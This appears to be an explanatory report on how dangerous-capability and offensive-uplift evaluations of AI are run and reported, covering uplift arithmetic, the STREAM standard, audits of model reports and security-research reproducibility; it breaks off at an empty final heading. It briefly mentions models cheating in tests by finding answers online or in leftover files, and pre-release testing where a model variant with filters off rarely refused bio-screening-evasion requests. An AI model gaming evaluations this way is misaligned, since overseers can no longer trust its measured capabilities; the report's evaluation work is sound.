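# Reporting Standards for Dangerous Capability Evaluations of AI: Controls and Disclosures for Offensive-Uplift Results

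## What is an offensive-uplift result, and how does it come to support a policy claim?

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do something that could cause serious harm, or help a person do it. Most of these tests concern attacks on computer systems, chemical and biological weapons, or AI systems that act outside human control. Developers usually run them before releasing a model and publish the results in a model report, also called a system card or model card.

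For attacks on computer systems, offensive uplift is the improvement in an attacker's success, speed or cost from using the AI, compared with what the attacker could do without it. Governments, companies and other institutions cite uplift results to support policy claims, which are statements about risk or safety meant to inform a decision. Examples include "This model lets amateurs break into company networks" and "This model is safe to release", neither of which follows directly from a test score.

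### Four kinds of test

Question benchmarks are the cheapest evaluations to run. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and a question benchmark works much like a written exam. For example, WMDP-Chem has 408 multiple-choice questions on knowledge relevant to chemical weapons, each with four options, so guessing yields about 25%. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a score of 62.4% for Beam, an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download), within a range of 58.6% to 78.2% for the models compared. The score measures knowledge, and the company notes that higher accuracy does not by itself demonstrate any operational ability.

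In a capture-the-flag challenge (CTF), the AI must retrieve a hidden string, the flag, from a deliberately vulnerable system. Reflection AI ran Beam on 50 unpublished challenges from the security-evaluation firm Irregular. The model worked alone, with up to 1,000 commands per challenge, and a challenge counted as solved only when the model produced the exact flag. The two best models in the comparison solved 31 of the 50 and the weakest solved 6. A cyber range is a larger, related exercise in which the attacker must complete a chain of steps in a simulated network, so it measures whether a system can sustain an operation as well as perform individual tasks. Both leave out much of what real attacks involve. Reflection AI says its CTF suite did not test hardened targets, active defenders or the discovery of new vulnerabilities at scale, among other things.

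In expert red-teaming, specialists act as adversaries. They probe the model for harmful help or unexpected weaknesses and change their approach as they learn, which a fixed benchmark does not allow. This flexibility makes results harder to compare. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, points out that the team's make-up, its instructions, the number of rounds and the tools available can all affect the outcome. If a red team finds nothing, that does not show that the risk is low.

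The last kind is the human uplift study. Researchers randomly assign participants to work with or without AI access, give both groups the same task, and compare the results. This is the only one of the four designs that measures uplift directly, but it is slow and expensive. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an account of current practice from an industry body of AI developers, says that comparisons built on automated benchmarks take only days and warns that uplift studies may not be feasible for every model.

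### Uplift is a difference

In its simplest form the definition is a subtraction:

uplift = success rate with the AI − success rate without it

An example with invented numbers shows why the first term is not enough. One group of people attempts a set of intrusion tasks with Model A, and another group attempts a different set with Model B. Comparable people then attempt each set with their usual tools and neither model.

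| | With the AI | Without it | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 88% | 2 points |
| Model B | 30% | 5% | 25 points |

Model B multiplied its users' success by six, while Model A's users did only what people like them could do anyway, even though the first column makes Model A look more dangerous. A score of 90% is compatible with an uplift of 90 points, zero, or less than zero if the AI misleads the people who rely on it. The last case is plausible, since *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reports that AI errors about the details of the equipment caused volunteers substantial confusion.

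Low scores are more informative about uplift than high ones. The success rate without the AI cannot be negative, so uplift cannot exceed the success rate with the AI. If people using a model complete 3% of the tasks, the model's uplift for those people on those tasks is at most three percentage points.

When a model attempts a CTF by itself, its score is at best a rough estimate of the first term, performance with the model. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) nonetheless recommends a "safety score" of 0.6 on CyBench, a CTF benchmark, as its threshold for uplift-based cyber risk. The framework presents this threshold as an early warning that a closer look is due, and a threshold that is easy to test is defensible for that purpose. But it doesn't measure uplift, because it leaves out the second term, performance without the model.

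AI can also help attackers without making them succeed more often. If someone who would have got in anyway now does so in a tenth of the time, the subtraction above gives zero, even though the practical gain is large. Some developers have therefore written thresholds in terms of cost or time. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) cites the AI company Magic, whose policy refers to a tenfold fall in an expert attacker's costs, and an early OpenAI framework that would have treated a more than twofold gain in productivity on key cyber tasks as high risk. OpenAI later dropped that figure, and Jackson and colleagues could not establish why.

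The word "uplift" has no settled meaning. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists several usages: RAND, a research organisation, counts any increase in human performance from AI access; the UK's AI Safety Institute reserves the term for help to bad actors with harmful tasks; and OpenAI has applied it to improvements from one model version to the next, with no humans in the comparison. Two reports can both state "no significant uplift" and have measured different things, so a reader has to check what each one compared.

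### Three claims of rising strength

Suppose Model X, working alone, solves 30 of 50 tasks on a cyber range. People might base three claims on this result.

The weakest claim is that Model X can do tasks of this kind. To support it, the evaluators need to show that the 30 successes did not come from shortcuts or scoring errors, and that the model would repeat them. They also need to state the configuration, meaning the settings of the AI system and of the target under which they got the result.

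A stronger claim is that Model X gives attackers more than they already had, and supporting it requires a comparison. Suppose people with the attackers' skills solve an average of 22 of the 50 tasks using ordinary tools, and similar people with Model X solve 33. The uplift is 22 percentage points, from 44% to 66%, so the success rate with Model X is one and a half times the rate without it. If the people without Model X had also solved 33, the claim about attackers would have no support, although the claim about what the model can do would still stand.

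The strongest claim is that Model X changes real-world risk, and for this the evidence has to come largely from outside the laboratory. The Frontier Model Forum lists the further quantities: how many potential attackers there are, how likely they are to try, and how often they would succeed under real conditions. A crude version of the sum is

expected yearly harm = attempts × chance of success × average damage

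In a hypothetical year, attackers make 400 attempts against real companies and 2% succeed, each costing $1 million on average, for a total harm of $8 million. If the full laboratory gain carries over, 3% succeed and the harm rises to $12 million. If defenders' monitoring catches the extra intrusions, the harm stays at $8 million. If the full gain carries over and the model also makes attacks cheap enough that attempts double, the harm rises to $24 million. The same trial result is therefore consistent with yearly harm that stays the same, grows by half or triples.

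*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) attempts this third step. It reports total risk with AI as a ratio to baseline risk without it, using estimates from human experts and from language models simulating experts, and finds that current systems raise the risk in nearly all of its attack scenarios. The ratios are based on judgement, and some of that judgement goes directly from the weakest claim to the strongest. For example, the estimators reasoned that an agent that could reach the top of a benchmark would probably manage real exploits too. That may well be right, and such a model has the merit of making the inference explicit, so a critic can substitute a different number.

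### "It is safe" is a claim too

Anyone who claims a model is harmless has the same burden. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the usual argument. Evaluators list ways an AI system could cause harm, design proxy tasks that stand in for the dangerous ones, try to get the model to perform them, and take some action if it succeeds. If it fails, they infer the model is safe to deploy.

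That inference assumes that the evaluators have thought of every relevant threat, that nobody can carry out the dangerous task without the ability the proxy tests, and that the elicitation (the effort to draw out the model's best performance through prompts, tools, training or budget) was good enough. Barnett and Thiergart think that evaluators with enough expertise may be able to justify these assumptions for human misuse, but can hardly do so at present for AI systems acting on their own. They would have regulators halt development wherever the justification is inadequate, though the list of assumptions is useful even to readers who reject that remedy.

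Reflection AI rated Beam's cyber risk "Limited", meaning no material shift between offence and defence and no material expansion of threats relative to comparable open-weight models. The test evidence was the set of 50 CTFs. The report calls strong performance on them "necessary but not sufficient evidence" of real-world uplift, so a very low score would be reassuring. Beam's score was middling. It solved 9 of the 14 easy challenges and about half of the medium ones. The company also concedes that it used a general-purpose scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and repeated attempts) and that a stronger one could raise the score materially. The rating therefore rests mostly on the comparison with other open models. That comparison can support the claim that Beam adds little to what anyone could already download, but 50 CTFs without a human comparison cannot establish whether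 attackers gain much from open models as a class.

In the biological half of the same report, Reflection AI concludes more than its evidence supports. Twenty people without scientific training spent five hours planning the reconstruction of a dangerous virus, ten of them with Beam and ten with Kimi K3, another open-weight model. Nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi users scored zero. Reflection AI acknowledges that the study was small and not statistically significant, yet concludes that neither model offers novices material uplift. The study had no group without AI, so it could not measure uplift directly. The low scores limit how large the uplift could be, but only loosely, since one non-zero score among ten people is compatible, at the usual 95% level of confidence, with a true rate of non-zero scores of up to about 45%. One Kimi user scored 56, about 85% of that group's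 total. Without a comparison group, it is hard to tell whether the model made the difference or the participant was unusually able.

### From the test to the decision

Developers judge test results against their frontier safety frameworks, in which they state in advance which capabilities would call for safeguards. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues. Several state their cyber thresholds in terms of uplift. Amazon's threshold is "material uplift" to a moderately skilled attacker beyond what other public tools provide; Microsoft writes of "meaningful uplift" and Google of "sufficient uplift". Jackson and colleagues object that such qualifiers have no clear definition and that the baseline is often missing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) makes the same complaint about "material uplift" in one framework, which refers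 to controlled trials as the way to measure it but never says how much would be material. With such wording, the company could decide either way even if a flawless trial showed 22 points for Model X.

A result seldom leads to a simple yes or no. A developer may add filters that block harmful requests, admit only trusted partners at first, or limit how much each user can do, and the Frontier Model Forum describes designated executives who make the final go/no-go decision. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all released models with additional safeguards against biological misuse. Bengio and colleagues report that OpenAI lacked "definitive evidence" of the danger and acted as a precaution, while Anthropic could not rule out that further testing would show its model had reached the relevant threshold. Neither company had established the second of the three claims. Both acted because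 they could not rule it out, which is reasonable where safeguards are a small burden compared with the possible harm. A developer that releases open weights has less room to take this approach, since it cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it.

The model report is often all that anyone outside the company sees. Governments, customers and security teams use it, as do regulators in the few jurisdictions that have begun to require parts of this process.

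### The test and its report

A test and its report can therefore differ in quality. If a developer runs an excellent trial but publishes only one sentence about it, outsiders have no grounds for relying on it. A full report of a weak trial lets readers see how little the trial supports. They can notice that a comparison group is missing, for example, though better reporting does not fix that flaw. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations.

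This report uses three terms from experimental science. Internal validity is the degree to which a difference between the groups came from the AI and not from something else, such as one group starting out more skilled. External validity is the degree to which the finding holds for people, tasks, settings and AI systems outside the study. Reproducibility means that other researchers get the same result when they run the same analysis on the same data.

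A study may be strong on one of these and weak on another, and the strength does not make up for the weakness. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* offers a practical check, a sentence with blanks for the population and task, the kind of AI access, the size of the effect with its margin of error, the comparison and the period of study. For Model X it might read, "Among junior security testers attempting 50 range tasks, access to Model X raised the share solved by 22 percentage points (95% interval 12 to 32), compared with the same tools without it, over two working days; anything about other attackers or defended networks needs further evidence." If an author cannot fill in the blanks, the claim probably goes further than the study supports.

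## What do existing reporting standards ask for, and do AI developers meet them?

*STREAM (ChemBio)*, first published in August 2025, is the most detailed standard for reporting dangerous capability evaluations, but it covers only chemical and biological benchmarks. As of December 2026, it appears that no later version has replaced it and that nobody has published an edition for cyber tests. Developers who report offensive-uplift results therefore have to draw on STREAM and on more general guidance on testing AI.

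### How STREAM works

In 2024, Luca Righetti, one of STREAM's authors, wrote a checklist for analysing developers' reports on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tests. The three lead authors each extended it independently, drawing on omissions they had noticed in recent model reports, and then merged their drafts. They revised the merged draft after comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, academia and AI companies. To check whether different readers would give similar scores, they had five people grade two model reports with a near-final version, then clarified the wording.

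The finished standard has 28 criteria in six groups. Each criterion has a "minimum", which earns half a point, and further requirements for "full credit", which earn the whole point. A report that doesn't meet the minimum scores zero on that criterion, even if it meets some of the further requirements. The table shows one criterion from each group.

| Group (number of criteria) | Minimum for one of its criteria | Added for full credit |
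|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance (3) | Whether a score could be strong evidence that the model has or lacks the capability | Which scores would count, why, and whether the evaluators chose them before the test |
| Test construction, grading and scoring (9) | Number of test items used | If the evaluators used only some items, the size of the full test and how they chose |
| Model elicitation (3) | Prompting, sampling, tools and scaffold | A detailed account, with limits on time or computation |
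| Model performance (3) | A margin of error | Number of runs |
| Baseline performance (5) | Number and qualifications of the people compared | How the evaluators recruited them |
| Results interpretation (5) | What evidence would have changed the conclusion | Whether the developer registered this in advance |

The threat-relevance criterion in the first row covers "rule-out" and "rule-in" scores. In STREAM's invented example, a developer registers in advance that a score below 60%, the level of science undergraduates, would be strong evidence that a model lacks expert skill at laboratory troubleshooting. A score above 60% would be only minor evidence that the model has the skill, because multiple-choice questions are easier than laboratory work. Without such a statement, readers cannot tell how the developer interprets a score of 55% or 70%.

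Under the interpretation group, developers have to say how long the safety team had to consider the results before release and whether anyone seriously disagreed about them. They also have to predict how much better the model might perform over the next three to six months as users find new ways to get more out of it. For an open-weight model, the forecast must cover the next 12 to 24 months.

STREAM gives all criteria the same weight and considers a report open to independent scrutiny only if it fully satisfies every criterion that applies. This makes the total score less useful than the individual grades. A report loses a whole point for not mentioning the scaffold, which could change the evaluation result severalfold. It also loses a whole point for leaving out an example question, which helps readers but has no effect on that result.

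STREAM also gives credit only for what appears in the model report. If a benchmark's original paper includes scores for human experts but the model report does not repeat them, the developer gets no credit for the baseline. This rule is useful because officials who rely on a model report are unlikely to look up the original papers. The exception is hazardous details, which a developer may withhold if an independent party attests to having seen them.

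Finally, the standard assesses only the quality of the reporting, not the quality of the test. It also doesn't cover red-teaming or human uplift studies, except for preliminary advice on uplift studies in an appendix. The appendix recommends that researchers disclose how they chose the task and their measures, and refers them to established guidelines for clinical trials, such as CONSORT.

### What a cyber version would have to add

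STREAM predicts that extending it to cybersecurity would be "relatively straightforward", and much of it carries over. Model versions, active safeguards, number of runs and margins of error matter as much in a cyber test as in a biological one. Several criteria already cover agentic tests, in which the AI uses tools over many steps, as it does in a CTF or a cyber range. They require the developer to report the number of subtasks, what counted as success, how the evaluators checked it, and the scaffold, tools and environment used.

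Most of the missing items concern the target. A virology question is the same for every model, whereas whether an attack works depends on the software it targets and which defences are switched on. A cyber version of the standard would have to require developers to report the target's software version and settings, and whether anyone was monitoring the network. Developers would also need to disclose whether the test's designers had planted the weakness, because finding a deliberate flaw in a puzzle is a different achievement from finding an accidental one in a working system.

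A cyber standard would also need more detail on scoring, because an AI can appear to break into a system when the test has an error or the AI has found a shortcut to the flag. Evaluators should report how they confirmed each success and whether they used negative controls, which are cases where the right outcome is "nothing found". The baseline criteria would also have to change. STREAM treats human experts as the usual comparison, but attackers already have scanners, published code and other AI models, so a comparison with an unaided person would exaggerate the uplift.

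These extra criteria are easier to write than to meet. STREAM starts with chemistry and biology partly because there seemed to be more agreement there on which capabilities are worrying. The cyber thresholds in company frameworks often depend on undefined terms such as "material uplift", and a developer cannot name a score that would rule out a capability that nobody has defined.

### The audit of three model reports

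Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compared OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM. The companies published these reports between April and June 2025, before STREAM existed, so the audit shows what developers chose to disclose without a standard. The results are probably better than the industry average at the time, because the auditors picked companies with comparatively detailed reports, while some others had published little or nothing.

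For most benchmarks, two of the three auditors graded the reporting independently and wrote down their reasons, but only one made the first assessment of the Gemini report. All three then discussed the disagreements and settled a few by majority vote. The auditors sent the grades to the companies' safety teams and considered objections before finalising them. All three had helped to write STREAM, so the audit did not test whether outsiders could apply it consistently.

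Reed and colleagues count 23 criteria instead of 28, apparently because some are alternatives, such as describing human graders or describing an automated grader. For each criterion, they recorded the best grade earned by any benchmark in the three reports. Eight criteria were met in full, eight only in part, and seven not at all.

The figure of 16 describes an imaginary report assembled from the best parts of three real ones. Reporting on individual benchmarks was much thinner:

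| Report | Benchmark | Criteria at least partly met |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | ProtocolQA, on laboratory procedures | 11 of 20 that applied |
| o3 | Long-form biorisk questions | 8 of 22 |
| Claude 4 | Best-reported benchmark | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Best-reported benchmarks | 5 of 19 |

Most of the standard is practicable, since at least one company had already published each of those 16 items. The companies could also have followed one another's example on some of what they left out. For example, all three used versions of the same virology test, but only Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals, and only OpenAI and Anthropic gave scores for human experts.

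The audit highlights three of the seven criteria that no report met: giving an example question from a benchmark, fully describing elicitation, and stating concretely which results would have changed the company's conclusion.

The example question should be the easiest item to supply. Anthropic's report included a private benchmark of 33 questions about biological weapons, and readers could not tell whether these tested recall of facts or the ability to plan. One question with the dangerous details blacked out would have helped, and publishing a single question carries little risk that future models will learn the test from their training data. Elicitation details are harder to disclose because they may help attackers or competitors. Reed and colleagues suggest publishing what is safe and showing the rest to an independent party.

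### A tie that depended on the answer format

The audit's best example of why such details matter comes from the Virology Capabilities Test, in which a model has to work out what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. SecureBio, which assesses AI models for biological risks, developed the test. OpenAI used a multiple-choice version with one correct answer per question, and o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. A reader of the o3 report would have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at this kind of virology.

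SecureBio recommends a harder format, in which the model must identify all the correct options. When SecureBio tested the two models this way, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier format may be saturated, meaning it can no longer separate a good model from a better one.

The format may not explain the whole discrepancy, because OpenAI used an early version of the test with slightly different questions. SecureBio also published its recommendation after the o3 report came out, so OpenAI could not have followed it. The example still shows that both pairs of scores can be correct yet lead to opposite conclusions about progress. OpenAI had explained a similar change to another benchmark, ProtocolQA, which it had converted from multiple choice to open-ended questions. It could have added a similar note about the virology test to warn readers not to make too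 much of the tie.

### Do the results support the conclusions?

Critics of the 2025 model reports objected that companies often declared their models safe based on results that did not support that conclusion. OpenAI's o3 matched or beat human experts on three of four biology tests, yet the company placed it just below its threshold for high risk without explaining what result would have put it above. For its cyber tests, Anthropic reported only that Claude Opus 4 generally did better than an earlier model on three ranges, so readers could not tell how close Opus 4 was to a dangerous level.

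The Gemini report left out a comparison with human experts that makes its results look very different. Google DeepMind charted Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on six chemical and biological benchmarks beside those of earlier Gemini models, and concluded that the model had not reached the company's threshold. Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts to the same chart. The model outperformed the experts on three benchmarks and was plausibly level with them on the other three, although the virology comparison favours the model because the experts had taken the harder version of the test.

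None of this proves that the models were dangerous, because a model can beat experts on written questions and still be of little use to a novice in a laboratory. The companies may have had good reasons to think this was true of their models. The complaint is that they did not give those reasons. A developer that believes a test is too easy for a high score to be alarming should say so and specify which harder test would change its mind.

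Developers have a partial defence. STREAM acknowledges that they are often in the best position to interpret their own results, because they know the model and the tests in detail. Reed and colleagues add that companies may reasonably prefer to weigh all the evidence together while the science is young, and that this kind of judgement is hard to register in advance. OpenAI already had internal "indicative thresholds", and Anthropic published thresholds for individual benchmarks, but not how they would combine into an overall rating.

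This is a good argument against a binding formula, but a weaker one against saying which results would be concerning. Reed and colleagues propose that, before testing, developers publish a set of results that would suggest a substantially higher risk than expected. Developers could still revise the set if they explained why. A company that did this would keep its discretion, but it could no longer quietly reinterpret a high score after seeing it.

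### Government guidance

Governments have also begun to publish guidance, though so far mainly on simpler tests. In January 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, released a draft called NIST AI 800-2, which gives voluntary guidance on choosing an automated benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. CAISI says that automated benchmarks cannot meet every evaluation objective and that it expects to write guidelines for other kinds of test. NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, invited comments on the draft until 31 March. No final version appears to have come out by early December.

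In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a best-practice document for outside evaluators that builds on the NIST draft. The network, until recently called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, is made up of ten governments and other public bodies, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union. Much of the document's advice is about keeping records. It recommends that evaluators note the model version, the company serving the model, the exact version of the test code and whether safeguards were on. It also recommends that they keep full logs and read them for signs of cheating, such as a model finding the answer online or in a file left in the test environment.

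The document also warns against tuning a model's prompts on the questions used for the final score, which it calls one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. As a rule of thumb, it suggests using 70 to 80% of the items for tuning and the rest for the final run, though it says absolute numbers matter more than percentages. This split is sensible for a large question benchmark, but with a set of 50 CTFs it would leave only 10 to 15 challenges for the reported result. A model that solved 6 of 12 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 21% to 79%. For cyber tests, evaluators might do better to tune on a separate set of challenges.

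The document's exclusions matter most for offensive uplift. It does not cover agentic tests, red-teaming, expert assessments or human uplift studies, although it notes that many of its practices also suit agentic tests. Of the four kinds of test used for uplift claims, only the question benchmark is fully within its scope. It also excludes the interpretation of results, which is needed to turn a score into a policy claim.

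The network chose these limits because new evaluators will probably run automated tests first. It recommends the NIST draft and a protocol from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents, for agentic tests, and guidance from RAND for uplift studies. An evaluator who wants to support a claim about attackers must therefore combine several documents, none of which covers every step from test to claim.

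### Evaluation Cards

In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) argue that another checklist may not help much if developers do not fill it in, because manual documentation duplicates work and has had little uptake. They reviewed 52 papers on evaluation practice and interviewed evaluators, engineers and policy staff. They then built a system that automatically gathers published results from wherever they appear and marks what is missing, whereas STREAM expects the developer to put everything in one report. The system offers a technical view for researchers and a plain-language summary for other readers.

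The database has about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. Most are ordinary benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics and coding, so the figures describe AI testing in general, of which dangerous capability evaluations are a small part. Reuel and colleagues checked each combination of model, benchmark and scoring method for a few basic settings needed to repeat the test. At least one was missing in 96.5% of cases. The maximum output length was missing in 95.6%, and the temperature, which controls how random the output is, in 93.9%. For agentic benchmarks, the plan and limits of the evaluation were always missing.

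Developers' own results had the largest gaps. The database had results from both the developer and an outside party for 180 model-benchmark pairs. The outside parties' entries included an average of 16.6% of the basic settings, and the developers' entries included none. Some of this gap may come from how the data was collected, since the system might miss settings that a developer mentions only in the text of a long report. But a reader who relies on the database still wouldn't find those settings.

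Independent confirmation was also rare. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result. In 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the project's 5% threshold. The threshold does not account for random variation between runs, so part of the disagreement is probably noise. Results that came only from the developer were more common for agentic benchmarks (15.1%) than for safety benchmarks (0.8%). That is a concern for cyber tests, because CTFs and ranges are agentic and their results depend heavily on how the evaluators set them up.

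There are also more specialised checklists, such as VERSIO-AI from *Frontier Lag* (2026), a study of how academic papers misrepresent AI capabilities. *Frontier Lag* favours incorporating the checklist into broader reporting standards and keeping a separate one only for evaluations that no such standard covers. A future cyber standard could likewise reuse existing items for model versions and settings, so that its writers could concentrate on targets and baselines.

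### Recent model reports on cyber capabilities

Both the models and the companies' conclusions about them have changed since the 2025 audit. In September 2026 OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as "Critical" for cybersecurity, its first model to receive that rating. According to InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026), the model found previously unknown vulnerabilities in a browser and an operating-system kernel in expert-led testing, and built working exploits for them.

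Evidence of this kind needs less statistical support than a claim of safety, because one confirmed success shows that a model can do something, but it is less informative about uplift. To work out what the model added, a reader would need to know how much the experts contributed, how many attempts failed, and what the same experts could have found in the same time without the model.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, separates the cyber evaluations that informed the assessment of Critical capability from "additional informational assessments". STREAM points out that readers often cannot tell which tests mattered to the decision, and this separation helps them do so.

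Outside evaluators published some of the clearest disclosures. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GPT-6.2 Astra and two other OpenAI models on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) includes details about the target and the safeguards that readers could not learn from a success rate alone. It states that security specialists had reviewed the network's design and that nobody had intentionally planted a way in. It also says the institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not show what members of the public could do with them.

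*GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reported the next day that the model completed the range in all 12 runs. It also carried a warning from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that organisations must reassess their resilience now. Twelve successes in 12 runs are strong evidence that the model can reliably break into this network, with a 95% confidence interval for its true success rate of about 74% to 100%. More runs on the same range would not show how far the result applies to other networks, which depends on how closely they resemble Zero Energy.

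SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), a biological assessment of the same model, shows how much a short account of the testing schedule can reveal. SecureBio says it received access on 26 October, sent preliminary findings four days later, and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the public release. It tested several variants of the model with different safeguards. One early variant, with an outer layer of filters switched off, rarely refused requests on a test about evading biological screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused all of them.

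If the published account had given only the final refusal rate, readers would not have learned that the testing had led to a change or how little time remained before release. AISI and SecureBio published their accounts on 1 and 2 December, two weeks after the model's public release.

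## What do security research's own reproducibility failures teach?

Reporting standards for AI tests are too new for anyone to know which omissions do the most damage, but academic security research has a longer record. Since 2018, several teams have rerun the code from papers at leading conferences or checked whether the experiments supported the conclusions. They found serious problems in work that had passed peer review, which most model reports never go through.

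### Missing and broken code

An artifact is the code, data and instructions that researchers release so that others can rerun a study. In *Get in Researchers; We're Measuring Reproducibility*, Olszewski, Lu and colleagues (2023) looked for the artifacts of 744 machine-learning papers published at the four leading security conferences between 2013 and 2022. They could obtain code for only 298 papers (40%). Of those 298 artifacts, 44% ran and 20% gave the published results, which is about 60 of the original 744 papers.

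The results of the other papers were not necessarily wrong. The team gave up on an artifact after an hour of debugging and capped training at ten hours, and some of the software was nearly ten years old. Most causes were mundane, such as missing files or unspecified software versions. One program printed only "DONE!", although its paper claimed a performance gain.

Rerunning code is also a limited check, because a bug that produced a wrong result the first time will produce it again.

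Of the 269 papers that did not release their data, 243 gave no reason. People who test offensive AI will often have a good reason to withhold material, but unless they state it, readers cannot tell whether the material is missing because of caution or carelessness.

### Have artifact committees helped?

Some conferences have artifact evaluation committees, whose volunteers test the code behind accepted papers and award badges to artifacts that are available, that work, or that reproduce the paper's results. USENIX Security was the first of the four leading conferences to introduce one, in 2020. Olszewski and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in the share of papers with code between the years before and after (p = 0.068).

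That test covered only whether code was available. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (Keita and Homan, 2026), which proposes tamper-evident records of experiments, cites it as if it also covered whether the code worked. In fact, artifacts that had gone through the USENIX committee worked more often, though there were too few for a statistical test.

A later study with more data found a benefit from artifact evaluation committees at one conference but not at another. *Reproducibility in Applied Security Conferences* (Olszewski, Lu and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,009 papers from four other applied security conferences. Only 3.9% had an artifact that ran and was designed to reproduce the paper's results. Two of the conferences, ACSAC and WiSec, had used committees since 2017. At ACSAC, artifacts that went through the committee were more likely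 to run than those that did not, by 7 to 54 percentage points (95% interval). At WiSec the interval was −18 to 27 points, so there was no clear difference.

The way the committees work may explain this. ACSAC's reviewers spend a month exchanging comments with the researchers, who can fix problems as they come up, while WiSec's reviewers only test what they receive. But researchers choose whether to submit, and those with tidier code may be more willing to, which would make a committee look more effective than it is.

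There is less evidence that conference policies increase sharing. Vansteenhuyse, Bols and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Those Who Share Are Lost*, analysed nearly 9,000 papers published at the four leading conferences since 2000. Sharing rose steadily, but recent policy changes did not consistently bring further increases. The policy changes did coincide with a move to more stable hosting.

Even a badge is weak evidence that an artifact will work later. *Even Verified Cybersecurity Research Artifacts Can Be Hard to Reuse* (Ballon, 2026) describes a study in which researchers at the University of Southern California tried to run 97 artifacts whose results a committee had already reproduced. About 12% had disappeared or lacked essential parts, and others needed special hardware or software. The team got 43 running within an hour. Three artifacts that worked during the study had stopped working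 four months later. Tests of AI models could stop being reproducible even sooner, since the developer may change or retire the model.

AI may make these checks less work. Heye, Kindermann and colleagues built an AI agent that set up 28% of the runnable security artifacts without human help (*Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs*, 2026). Newer agents would probably set up more.

For its 2026 conference, USENIX accepted papers only if researchers shared their artifacts or gave a convincing reason not to, though checks that the code works remain optional. A paper can lose its place if reviewers reject the reason. The rules mention exploits for undisclosed vulnerabilities as a possible exception and allow restricted access to sensitive files, but researchers must still publish everything else. The IEEE S&P conference only "strongly encouraged" sharing that year. The USENIX approach would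 suit offensive-uplift studies because researchers could not withhold a whole study over one dangerous file.

### Code that runs but misleads

An experiment can be reproducible and still badly designed. Heye and colleagues point out that artifact evaluation often misses design flaws because it focuses on rerunning the code.

In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2022), the best-known catalogue of such flaws, Arp and colleagues checked 30 papers from leading conferences for ten common pitfalls. Sampling bias, where the data do not represent what the system would meet in practice, affected 90% of the papers at least partly. For example, if researchers collect harmless phone apps from one store and malicious apps from others, a malware detector may learn to recognise the store instead of the malware. It would then score well in the test but miss malicious apps from the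 first store.

Another pitfall on the list is the base-rate fallacy, which means ignoring how rare attacks are. Suppose a detector catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of normal events. If half the events in the test are attacks, 99% of its alarms are correct. On a network where one event in 10,000 is an attack, only about 1% of its alarms are correct.

Tests of offensive AI can have a similar problem. If every target in the test contains a vulnerability, an AI that always reports one will never be wrong. Its score would not measure how much time an attacker would waste on false leads.

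Research on fuzzing offers a closer parallel to AI agents. A fuzzer looks for bugs by feeding software many varied inputs and watching for crashes. It makes random choices, so the same fuzzer can do well in one run and badly in the next. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (Klees et al., 2018) reviewed 32 papers and found problems with every evaluation. Most papers did not report repeated runs, and those that did generally lacked a statistical test of whether the difference between fuzzers could be due to chance.

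Results also depend heavily on what researchers count. In one experiment, tens of thousands of crashes that a common method treated as distinct came from nine bugs. Readers therefore can't tell from a report of "thousands of crashes" how many vulnerabilities an AI found.

The problems continued after these criticisms. Schloegel and colleagues (2024), in *SoK: Prudent Evaluation Practices for Fuzzing*, surveyed 150 papers from 2018 to 2023 and found that many still lacked statistical tests or compared their fuzzer with a weak or unsuitable baseline. They also tried to reproduce eight of the papers and, according to Olszewski and colleagues, had difficulty reproducing all the original claims. Some vulnerabilities that researchers had registered in the public CVE catalogue were of doubtful quality, so a CVE identifier does not guarantee that a bug matters for security.

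### Nine pitfalls in research on language models

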